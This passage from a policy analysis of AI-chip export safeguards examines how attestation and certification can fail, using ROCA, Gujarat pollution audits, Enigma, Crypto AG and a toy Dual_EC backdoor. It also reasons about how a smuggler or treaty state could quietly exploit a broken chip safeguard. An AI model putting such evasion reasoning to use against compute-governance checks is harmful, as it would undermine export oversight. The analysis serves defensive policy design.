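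Some companies add their own protections. Meta told Ars Technica that WhatsApp's system had further defences to stop attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that attackers could take secrets from the enclave. Officials should therefore ask about the whole system, not just the processor inside it.

### What the vendors have done since

AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). The researchers suggested software changes, which they expected to be expensive. At the time, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. This is much less reassuring to an export official than to a hospital, because a smuggler would hide a successful attack and governments were not yet relying on attestation to control exports.

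Updates will not repair the processors already in use, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on this technology. The author sees more promise in Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so old endorsements no longer apply. When the author wrote, participation was voluntary and Intel had not yet released the tools.

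Such an endorsement could help the hospital a great deal. A signature from Google could show that a server was inside one of its data centres, which, the author notes, have armed guards, biometric entry checks and constant surveillance. The export official, however, would get a signature from the company she suspects, so she would need the endorsement to come from someone else, such as a landlord she had vetted who controlled access to the building.

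Intel's attestation service now checks a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure (Intel, 2026). This saves customers work and could catch a mismatch between the two, but a single result for the whole system also makes it easier to forget that the processor and GPU have different exclusions.

### What a certificate covers

Outsiders cannot easily check vendors' claims. Nertney writes, for example, that Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key it burns into each H100. An official cannot confirm this by looking at a chip, but an evaluator with access to the factory could at least examine the procedure.

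Two certification schemes are especially common. FIPS 140 is a US government standard, also used by Canada, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and creates digital signatures. Common Criteria is an international standard for many kinds of security product. Under both, the vendor normally chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product. A certification body, usually part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

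| | FIPS 140 | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory evaluates | A cryptographic module in named versions | A product, or part of one, in named versions and settings |
| Requirements | Set by the standard, at four levels | Set out in a "security target", normally supplied by the vendor |
| Physical attacks | Little protection required at level 1, the most at level 4 | Covered if the security target includes them |
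| What remains open | The security of everything outside the module | Threats and surroundings that the target leaves out |

A GPU could contain a certified encryption module even if no laboratory had tested whether the GPU's owner could forge a location report. An official reading a Common Criteria certificate should start with the assumptions in the security target. If it assumes a locked room and trustworthy staff, the certificate gives her no assurance against attacks by the staff.

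Certification can cover an attacker who holds the device. Evaluators of smart-card chips routinely consider such attacks, because a thief can take a stolen bank card to a laboratory. Governments could ask for similar evaluations of AI chips by writing a protection profile, which is a set of requirements for a whole type of product, and naming the owner as an attacker in it. Evaluators would then at least have to consider attacks by the owner.

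### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

Certified products can still have serious flaws. In October 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"), a weakness in a code library from the German chipmaker Infineon. Since 2012 at the latest, the library had been producing weak keys that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. Products with the flaw held FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates.

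At least a billion chips worldwide had the weakness, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). They included trusted platform modules, which store keys and sign attestations, in ordinary computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu.

Estonia's case is the best known because Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, vote and collect prescriptions. Researchers told the Authority about the problem on 30 August 2017, according to Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-American newspaper. The newspaper put the number of cards at nearly 750,000. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) later gave 760,000, and the Authority's May 2018 review gave 800,000, which looks rounded.

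The affected cards were issued between 16 October 2014 and 26 October 2017, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017), so Estonia kept issuing flawed cards for about eight weeks after the warning. Global Voices dates the suspension of the certificates to 4 November, while Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reports that it happened on Friday, which was 3 November. Both would be right if the authorities acted around midnight.

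Vaba Eesti Sõna reported a legal argument for the delay, which was that a theoretical risk was not enough to revoke every affected card, but a successful attack on an actual card would be. That standard makes sense if revoking cards too early would leave people without services, but it is dangerous when a competent attacker would hide a successful attack.

The estimated cost of an attack also fell quickly. Ars Technica reported that two cryptographers, Bernstein and Lange, had suggested graphics cards might bring the average energy cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key down to $2,000. At that price, breaking 760,000 keys would cost about $1.5 billion, so most Estonians had little to fear from mass forgery. But a criminal might well pay $2,000 to impersonate one rich person. A smuggler would also pay it to forge reports from a chip that earned him $10,000, so a weakness that is tolerable in an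 identity card could ruin an export safeguard.

Estonia recovered fairly well, because people could renew their certificates over the internet and the cards contained more than one cryptographic library. It could not simply return to in-person visits and handwritten signatures, because nearly 5,000 public and private services used the card and for most of them these were no longer an acceptable substitute. The Authority also found that vendors and the official international channels had failed to warn it in time. A regulator who relies on the certifier or vendor to report every weakness may therefore learn of some too late.

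Nothing here suggests that Infineon's payments led a laboratory to ignore the flaw. A competent, honest evaluator can miss a subtle mathematical weakness. A product can also conform to a weak standard, as products using the Dual_EC random-number generator did. But payment is a separate reason for caution, and an experiment in India shows how much it can matter.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

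*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required each plant to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year. On paper, the precautions were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licences if they filed false reports.

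The plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly put 233 plants into a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

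To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent engineers to plants in the old one, without telling the auditors beforehand.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

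"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors found only 7% of plants above the particulate limit, while the engineers' recheck found 59%. At least 52 of every 100 plants therefore passed the audit but failed the recheck, more than half of the 93 that passed. Pollution varies from day to day, so some honest differences are to be expected, but that variation would not explain why the auditors' readings bunched just under the limit.

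Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so hiring better people cannot alone explain the improvement. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

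The regulator considered the old audits unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the audits wasted money more than they created false assurance. A foreign official who saw only the certificates and the pass rate could have found them far more convincing.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Security laboratories have closer government oversight than the Gujarat auditors did, and nobody has shown that the laboratories falsify results at a similar rate. Still, BIS could adopt much of the design at little cost. It could assign the laboratory, pay it from a fund that all chipmakers contribute to, and send some products to a second laboratory without telling the first.

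Rechecks of this kind would catch careless or dishonest evaluators, but might not have caught ROCA, because a second laboratory using the same methods could easily have missed it too. To find such flaws, BIS would also need evaluators who are free to try methods the standard does not require.

### Security theatre

An elaborate certificate or a prominent tracking system can reassure people whether or not it works. The security expert Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer (Glaskowsky, 2008, *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*). One example in Mother Jones is the guard who looks at photo IDs in an office lobby, although nobody has explained how having an ID makes a visitor harmless.

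*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that security theater, which Schneier had often called a waste, can be valuable when people are more frightened than the facts justify. His example was a hospital that put electronic bracelets on newborn babies to prevent abductions. The United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years, or roughly one for every 375,000 births. The bracelets did little to change that risk, but they helped mothers relax when staff took a baby away for tests.

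By the same reasoning, a visible chip safeguard could be useful even if it stopped few smugglers. Suppose one alarming news story makes Congress want to ban sales to an ally whose companies have an excellent record. A location check might calm legislators enough to allow sales that the evidence already supported. The same check would do harm if it calmed them about a buyer they had good reason to fear. Schneier's test is whether the measure brings people's feelings closer to the real risk, and he thinks most security theatre fails it.

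Enclaves provide real security when they protect a hospital's records from malware. But they were never meant to stop the hardware's owner, so an official who uses them for that purpose can end up with little more than the appearance of security.

### Who gains from overstating, and who from understating

Vendors have the most obvious motive to overstate how well a safeguard works. Customers with secrets will pay more for a protected chip, and a seller that can promise reliable tracking may be able to keep selling in markets that governments would otherwise close. Nvidia had a similar interest in reassuring people about Megaspeed.

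Agencies may overstate too, though this is an inference from their incentives. An agency that approved exports because of a safeguard would embarrass itself by questioning it. It may also need the safeguard to work if it has too few inspectors to do the job another way.

Mother Jones quotes Schneier as saying that politicians naturally want to do something after a crisis. They also want voters to see that they have acted, and a law that requires tracking is easier to explain than a larger inspection budget. Once the law passes, its sponsors have little reason to publicise its weaknesses.

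Treaty advocates may be tempted to overstate how well safeguards work, because governments will not sign an agreement they think nobody can check. An advocate who believes a treaty would prevent a catastrophe might describe a promising prototype as if it were ready. Opponents may be tempted to treat every laboratory attack as proof that verification is hopeless.

Companies that resist a mandate benefit from making safeguards sound weak, costly or dangerous. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's Reber opposes building remote shutdown controls into GPUs. His warning deserves attention because a control that a government can use may also attract attackers, but Nvidia would have to build and answer for any control that Congress required. It therefore has reasons to emphasise to customers that its chips are secure, and to Congress that extra controls are risky. These positions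 are compatible, because attestation and a kill switch do different things, but an official who hears only one position will get an incomplete picture.

Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Intel gains nothing commercially by telling customers which attacks its processors don't protect against, so these exclusions are more informative than its advertising. A chipmaker that opposed a mandate but admitted in writing that it could comply would likewise be more convincing than one hoping to sell the required product. Congress could therefore ask Nvidia to repeat under oath the private admission that Representative Foster describes.

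## Enigma, and why a state hides that it has broken a system

Vendors and agencies may exaggerate how strong a safeguard is, and anyone who has secretly broken it has good reason not to correct them. The best-documented case is Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine in the Second World War. Britain and its allies read Enigma messages for most of the war. The German navy investigated its losses several times and each time concluded that the machine was safe. Britain did not admit breaking Enigma until 1974.

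### The machine and its settings

Enigma looked like a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and a set of wired wheels called rotors. The current then lit a lamp that showed the enciphered letter. The rotors moved with every keystroke, so typing the same letter twice usually gave different results. A receiver with an identical machine and the same settings could type in the enciphered text and read off the original.

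An Enigma machine with three rotors chosen from five had slightly more than 2^67 possible settings, or about 1.5 × 10^20, according to Cromwell International's *Bletchley Park, Allied Code-Breaking Center*. Trying them all at a million settings a second would take nearly five million years. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that the manufacturer used large numbers of this kind to advertise Enigma in the 1920s.

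The number is accurate, but it measures only the difficulty of trying every setting. Enigma could never turn a letter into itself, which helped codebreakers work out where a guessed phrase could fit in a message. German units made good guesses easier by sending whole messages word for word in several ciphers. A machine called a bombe then tested each guess in a way that bypassed most of the plugboard's effect. Without the plugboard, only about a million rotor arrangements remained.

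*Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's declassified history from the US National Security Agency, reports that German experts believed an attack on Enigma would need a large installation of punched-card machines. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told the Germans that the British and Americans had a very large "park" of such machines, but nobody followed up the remark, which was apparently a garbled reference to the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park.

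### Proof from Poland

The Germans had even better evidence in late 1939, when they found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers. Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma for several years. German investigators identified a weakness in how operators sent the settings for each message. They corrected it in 1940 and had the plugboard swap ten pairs of letters instead of six. But they doubted that the Poles had exploited the weakness, because that would have taken a great deal of punched-card work or a special machine, which the Poles had in fact built.

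The discovery did not reach everyone who relied on Enigma. The army officer who held the Polish documents was on bad terms with his counterpart at the armed forces high command and never let him see them. Meyer thinks the army probably never told the navy about the deciphered messages either.

### The navy's inquiries

| Date | What raised suspicion | Explanation the navy preferred |
|---|---|---|
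| September–October 1941 | Convoys were evading U-boats, and a British submarine appeared at a secret refuelling point | Direction finding, sightings and possibly treason |
| Early 1943 | The Allies seemed to know where U-boats were waiting | Airborne radar |
| August 1943 | Allied forces kept appearing at U-boat meetings, and an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading U-boat orders | Radar and treason |
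| March 1944 | Two supply ships had gone down within about a month in a remote part of the Indian Ocean | At first, captured or betrayed keys; later, direction finding |

Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and from 1943 the whole navy, often questioned whether the navy's ciphers were secure. The Naval War Staff, the navy's operational headquarters, reassured him with advice from the communications service. That service was also responsible for protecting the ciphers, so its staff were judging their own work.

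The 1941 inquiry shows how careful people could reach the wrong answer. According to a digest by the Naval Submarine League of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, the staff examined four incidents:

- A British message listed U-boats in southern waters while they were still on their way there. The staff noted that they had used their radios west of Spain and that one had sunk a tanker, so the British could have located them by direction finding, which means taking bearings on a radio signal from several places.
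- A British submarine surprised U-boats at a refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands. The staff thought a real trap would have involved more than one submarine.
- The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, perhaps with their Enigma machines. The staff believed that both crews had had time to destroy the most important code books.
- A British order about shipping near the St Paul Rocks seemed to reflect U-boat patrols. The staff attributed it to air reconnaissance, sightings, direction finding and good British staff work.

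Each explanation was plausible, but explaining the incidents one by one made the overall pattern look weaker than it was. Suppose the staff had started with a 5% suspicion, and that each incident was twice as likely if the British were reading Enigma. Any one of them would raise the suspicion only to about 10%, but all four together would raise it to about 46%. (This assumes that the incidents were independent. A very good British direction-finding network could have explained several of them at once.)

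By October 1941 the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, and all 15 Allied convoys that month avoided the U-boat patrol lines. The German navy's wrong diagnosis still led it to give Atlantic U-boats a separate cipher and, in February 1942, to add a fourth rotor, which kept the Allies from reading those U-boats' messages until December.

According to Weapons and Warfare, Dönitz wrote in his war diary in 1943 that the enemy's information seemed to come mainly from airborne radar, apart from two or three doubtful cases. This false explanation was convincing because radar was helping the Allies find U-boats. He also took his successes against convoys in March 1943 as a sign that his messages were secure.

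The 1944 alarm was harder to dismiss because Allied patrols were unlikely to find two ships by chance in such a remote area. A U-boat captain who had watched one of them sink radioed that someone must have systematically compromised the refuelling arrangements. According to a US Navy history, *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, the German navy sent out emergency settings within 48 hours. These settings relied on crew members' names and service numbers. They would have stopped an enemy with a stolen list of keys, but not one who was breaking the cipher mathematically. American codebreakers followed the whole alarm by reading the messages about it.

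Soon afterwards the Americans made a mistake that could have revealed they were reading Enigma messages. They put a U-boat's position, which they knew from one of those messages, into a report that German codebreakers then read. U-boat command asked the captain when the enemy had seen him. He said he knew of no Allied sighting, but he had used his radio at about that position, so direction finding could account for the report.

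A more useful test was to attack the cipher. In 1944 the German navy had a lieutenant named Frowein study Enigma's security, and within a few months he showed that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late. The Allies were more systematic and set up teams to attack their own ciphers, as Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* notes. According to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, they began to suspect one of their naval ciphers in February 1943, established in May that the Germans were reading it, and changed it in June. Reading German messages made the breach much easier to detect, because the Allies could see what the Germans knew.

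Ratcliff attributes the German failure to recognize that Enigma was broken to wishful thinking and poorly coordinated agencies. Meyer thinks the Germans suspected more than they admitted after the war. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50% secure and banned operational orders by radio. Both explanations could be right, since the Germans suspected that the enemy was reading some messages but usually blamed traitors or stolen keys.

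A redesigned rotor that would have made Enigma much harder to break was ready for production in February 1943, but the German armed forces delayed a decision because they still considered the machine secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the rotors, which were nearing completion when the war ended.

### How Britain protected the secret

Britain had to use Enigma intelligence without revealing that it could read the messages. Commanders could act on a message only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a radio bearing, could explain their knowledge. Reports often attributed the information to "Boniface", an invented secret agent in German command offices. Attacks on ships and U-boats were a particular problem because crews might survive and wonder how the enemy had found them. The Allies often sent an aircraft to "discover" the target first. They did not always do this before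 attacks at U-boat meeting points, and those attacks caused some of the worst alarms.

Records do not support the popular story that Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry on 14 November 1940 to protect the Enigma secret. The story comes largely from *The Ultra Secret*, a 1974 memoir by the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham, published before those records were released. The British had learned from Enigma messages that a major raid was coming, but they had not matched the code names for its targets to Coventry. Churchill thought London was the likely target and turned back from a trip to the country to be there. The Royal Air Force identified Coventry as the target that afternoon from German navigation beams and sent up fighters, which had almost no success.

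Secrecy continued after the war, when other countries were still using Enigma. Station HYPO's *the last days of the enigma* (2025) reports that American codebreakers in the East German section worked on Enigma messages until 1956. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, the former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, was still sure that nobody had regularly read the navy's ciphers. Ratcliff reports that Bonatz took the Allies' silence as further proof, because he believed they would have boasted of such a triumph. But the Allies were almost as likely to stay silent if they had broken Enigma as if they had not, so their silence was very weak evidence.

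### When to use a secret capability

A state that always hides a secret capability gains nothing from it, while one that uses it carelessly may soon lose it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for someone who has found a way into a rival's computers. It depends on three things:

- The stakes s are what the owner would gain by using the capability now. The owner knows today's stakes, but only how likely each level is in future.
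- Stealth S is the chance that the capability still works next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence P is the chance that it still works next year if the owner does not use it.

The owner chooses a threshold T and uses the capability whenever the stakes reach it. Write f for the share of years in which this happens, G for the average stakes in those years, and w for the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The capability's total value V is then

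V = f × (G + w × S × V) + (1 − f) × w × P × V,

which solves to

V = f × G / [1 − w × P + f × w × (P − S)].

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices. Using the capability now is worth s + w × S × V, and waiting is worth w × P × V. Using it is at least as good as waiting if s is at least

T = w × V × (P − S).

Suppose a die roll decides each year's stakes, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. If the owner acts on a roll of 3 or more, f is 4/6, G is 4.5, and V is 3 / 0.52, or about 5.77. The formula gives a threshold of 0.9 × 5.77 × 0.4, or about 2.1, so acting on 3 or more is the best policy. On a roll of 2, waiting is slightly better than using the capability, with a value of 4.15 compared with 4.08.

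Axelrod and Iliev note that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, so they change the six possible stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With w and P as before, the best policy depends on stealth as follows.

| Stealth S | Threshold T | When to use the capability | Share of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3 | Stakes of 16 or 32 | One third |
| 0.4 | 7.3 | Stakes of 8 or more | Half |
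| 0.7 | 2.6 | Stakes of 4 or more | Two thirds |
| 0.8 | 0 | Always | All |

This helps to explain the reconnaissance flights. A convincing cover story raises S, so the owner can use the secret for smaller gains. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early when it stopped exporting rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010. Its hold over the market might have lasted for years, but China could not hide the cutoff, and other countries responded by investing in new sources.

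### Constant, quiet use of a broken chip safeguard

Axelrod and Iliev did not discuss AI chips, but their model suggests that a smuggler who can forge location reports should do so all the time. The enemy can investigate the loss of a supply ship, but when a smuggler runs a diverted chip for another day, the official sees the same valid report as the day before. Each use therefore reveals little, so S is close to P and the threshold is close to zero. Nobody has tested this inference on real evasion.

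Moving 10,000 chips at once could attract attention that moving a few hundred would not, so a patient smuggler would probably limit the size of each shipment rather than how often he uses the forged reports.

A state in a treaty might instead quietly exploit a broken safeguard for years and save an obvious violation, such as one huge training run far above the agreed limit, for a crisis in which it expected the treaty to collapse anyway. Its partner would then learn little from ten years without an obvious violation. Axelrod and Iliev likewise warn against judging one's own weaknesses by what happens when the stakes are low.

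### When the relying state finds the break

The relying state may also want to keep quiet once it discovers a break. It may want to watch the smugglers and learn who their buyers are. The agency that approved the exports may want to avoid embarrassment. Or the government may believe that an imperfect treaty still prevents most violations and that a public accusation would destroy it.

If smugglers divert 20,000 chips a year, as in the earlier example, a state that silently watches them for three months lets another 5,000 through. Suppose the smugglers would respond to an immediate fix by finding another method and moving 20,000 chips the following year. Silence then reduces the expected number of diverted chips only if it gives investigators more than a 25% chance of breaking up the network. Avoiding embarrassment is a much worse reason to stay silent, because it protects only the agency's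 reputation while the losses continue.

Silence can also mislead people on the same side. If an intelligence agency finds that smugglers are forging reports but does not tell BIS, the export official is in much the same position as the German navy, which probably never heard about the Polish messages. The agency could tell a few people at BIS and have them send inspectors to the suspicious sites on visits that look routine. Like the reconnaissance aircraft, the visits would give the smugglers an innocent explanation for what BIS knew. Allied governments that rely on the same reports would still need a warning.

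Other people may reveal a break that a government wants to hide. Some companies pay bounties to researchers who report flaws in their products. Axelrod and Iliev expect that more searching for flaws will make each secret less likely to last, which will encourage owners to use their secrets sooner. This side effect matters little for a chip safeguard if smugglers already use the break all the time. In the die game with S equal to P, lowering both from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the secret's value from 12.5 to about 6.4.

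Bounties have to compete with what smugglers will pay. Reports from around 2013 put the most valuable software exploits at more than $100,000, but a smuggler who expects to make $100 million from 10,000 chips could pay far more. A bounty is therefore more likely to attract researchers who would never sell to a smuggler anyway.

Whistleblowers may be more useful, especially if the law gives them a share of the fines, as the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would. But the Enigma case is a warning about relying on them. Thousands of people worked on the Allied codebreaking, yet it stayed secret from the public for about three decades. When information leaked, the German navy gave it too little weight. The Naval War Staff called the 1943 report from its agent in America "very improbable", although it ordered another check.

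The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, a board from several agencies weighs the intelligence value of keeping a flaw secret against the risk to the product's users. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, has a seat on the board, so the department should hear of any chip safeguard flaw that the board considers. But the charter allows exceptions, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts what the government can reveal.

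A treaty could set a firmer rule, such as giving a party that found a break 90 days to investigate in secret before it had to tell the other parties. Smugglers could divert more chips during the delay, but the other parties would know how long a party could hide a break without violating the treaty.

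## Crypto AG and Juniper equipment with hidden weaknesses

After the Second World War, American and West German intelligence bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and built weaknesses into its products so that they could read other governments' messages. This was easier than finding weaknesses themselves, as the Allies had to do with Enigma. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries. At Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, intruders got into the company's systems and altered the encryption in its firewalls, and Juniper shipped the altered version to its customers. Both cases matter for chip safeguards because an official who trusts a signed report also trusts the maker's keys and everyone with access to them.

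### Who owned Crypto AG

Miller's Washington Post investigation, *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), drew on a CIA history finished in 2004 and an oral history compiled in 2008 by officials of the BND, the German foreign intelligence service. Both accounts come from the agencies that ran the operation and present it as a triumph. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, later examined the CIA history for its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The committee accepted the history as authentic but found some of its details about Switzerland wrong.

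The agencies' control grew in stages. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, supplied much of the technology.

| Date | Event | What the agencies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Over dinner, founder Boris Hagelin agrees with the American cryptologist William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries the US approves | Who could buy the best machines |
| 1960 | The CIA pays Hagelin $855,000 to renew the deal, plus $70,000 a year | The same, with money for marketing |
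| 1967 | Crypto launches an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA designed | The design |
| 1970 | The CIA and the BND buy the company for about $5.75 million | The whole company, half each |
| 1993–94 | The BND sells its half to the CIA for $17 million | The CIA controls it alone |
| 2018 | The owners sell off the remaining assets | Nothing, according to the successor companies |

The sources differ on when the BND left Crypto AG. Miller dates the agreement to September 1993, GPDel puts the withdrawal at the end of that year, and Crypto Museum lists the CIA as sole owner from 30 June 1994. All three could be right if the transfer took several months.

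Crypto's biggest customer in 1981 was Saudi Arabia, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. India, Pakistan and the Vatican also bought its machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, because they suspected the company of ties to the West.

### How the weakness worked

These machines produce a long stream of characters that looks random and combine it with the message. The receiver's machine produces the same stream and removes it. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that an electronic circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself after a fairly short interval.

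When the stream repeats, a codebreaker can cancel it out by subtracting one enciphered message from another. Suppose the letters are numbered from A = 1, and the machine adds 9 to an H in one message and, after repeating itself, adds 9 to a D in another. The enciphered values are 17 and 13. Their difference is 4, the same as the difference between H and D, so the codebreaker learns how far apart the original letters are without knowing the 9. With enough such overlaps, she can work out both texts. According to Miller, the rigged designs sometimes cut a task of months to seconds.

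Iran suffered badly from its reliance on Crypto machines. American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on them during the war with Iraq, and according to the CIA history, they could read 80% to 90% of Iran's communications. At that rate, they would have been able to read at least 15,000 of the messages. Had Iran used other equipment, the share would probably have been below 10%, or fewer than 1,900 messages. An Iranian official with no cipher machine would at least have known not to send secrets by radio.

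### Keeping customers and staff from finding out

A law firm in Liechtenstein hid Crypto AG's owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and don't require a registered owner. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

Crypto AG also made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. A friendly government that tested its own machine would have found it secure and might have vouched for the brand in good faith. Anyone evaluating AI chips for export faces a similar problem if the vendor supplies the sample, because the chips or firmware that reach a particular country may differ from that sample.

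Crypto's engineers were harder to deceive than its customers. Managers told them the designs came from the German company Siemens, which was advising the firm, but two engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, became convinced that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. Crypto made 50 machines with the algorithm before executives noticed and sold those machines to banks to keep them from governments.

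Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA quickly noticed and complained that Syrian diplomatic messages had become unreadable, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. Customers had no comparable way to notice the weaknesses.

In 1979 the agencies recruited a respected Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, as Crypto's scientific adviser. His reputation discouraged colleagues from challenging the designs he brought them. The agencies agreed that a rigged algorithm had to be undetectable by standard statistical tests and that, if someone found the weakness, the company had to be able to pass it off as a mistake. Testing the output for randomness was therefore of little use to a buyer.

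### Why buyers trusted a Swiss company

Most governments could not judge a cipher algorithm, but they could consider which country it came from. An American or Soviet machine carried an obvious risk, while a Swiss one came from a country outside both alliances. GPDel notes that Swiss-based companies benefit abroad from Switzerland's neutral image, and that foreign intelligence services may want to operate behind a Swiss company for that reason.

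Swiss neutrality was poor evidence about the owners of a private company, even if it was reasonable evidence about the Swiss government's motives. It also made Crypto AG more attractive to spies, because buying a trusted name was easier than building one. The CIA and the BND bought the company for less than a third of what it earned in annual sales five years after the purchase.

A treaty on AI might similarly ask a company in a neutral country to make the verification equipment. The parties would then need to know who owned the company, and each would need to take some of the equipment apart. The Swiss government's experience supports the need for inspection. GPDel believes Crypto never supplied the government with weak machines, and stresses that Swiss officials could inspect the devices they bought and even influence the design.

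### Warnings that did not end the sales

Argentina suspected its Crypto machines after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Widman flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and assured the Argentines that their main Crypto machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. A plausible lesser fault had drawn attention away from the real one, as in the German navy's inquiries into Enigma.

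In 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin disco killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. When President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya in response, he described what Libya's embassy in East Berlin had reported to Tripoli. Listeners could infer that the United States was reading Libyan messages. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and Iranian officials questioned a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, at length that year. But Iran did not act on its suspicions until 1992.

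Iran arrested Bühler, a Crypto salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Crypto paid $1 million for his release with money the BND secretly supplied. Bühler did not know who owned the company or that its machines were weak. This made him useful to the operation, because he could not reveal the truth under interrogation and could deny it sincerely.

Back in Switzerland, Bühler took his suspicions to the press. Crypto's chief executive disputed the charges on television in 1994, although Miller reports that he knew they were true. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran, surprisingly, resumed buying almost at once, perhaps because it had no safe alternative or didn't know of one. After the BND left, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third, so a customer who left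 Crypto could have ended up buying from another company the CIA backed.

The Swiss police investigated Crypto AG twice. In 1977 the company's former head of research told them that German and American intelligence owned it and had it weaken the machines it exported. An army signals office advised obtaining a machine sold abroad, but it took until 1982 to get one. A year later the office could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although its circuits did not match the manual.

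In the second investigation, in 1994 and 1995, the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any tampering, and the police never established who the owners were. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993. It was collecting technical details to read the weak machines' messages itself, so it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto. In 1997, at Crypto's request, the police sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive findings. A worried customer could have mistaken such a letter for proof that the police had cleared the company.

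When the full story came out in 2020, the governments that had been spied on stayed particularly quiet. Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

### How Dual_EC could hide a secret

Encryption keys come from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The Dual_EC method generates such numbers using two public constants, P and Q. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that makes the output predictable.

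A toy version with small numbers shows how. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The designer picks Q = 5 and a secret number, 3. P is then 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The designer publishes P and Q but not the 3.
2. The generator holds a hidden number, say 7. Its output is Q⁷, which leaves 17.
3. The generator then replaces its hidden number with P⁷, which leaves 14. The next output is Q¹⁴, which leaves 13.

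An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the secret calculates 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14. That is the new hidden number, so she can predict the 13 and every later output. This works because P is Q³, so cubing Q⁷ gives the same result as raising P to the seventh power.

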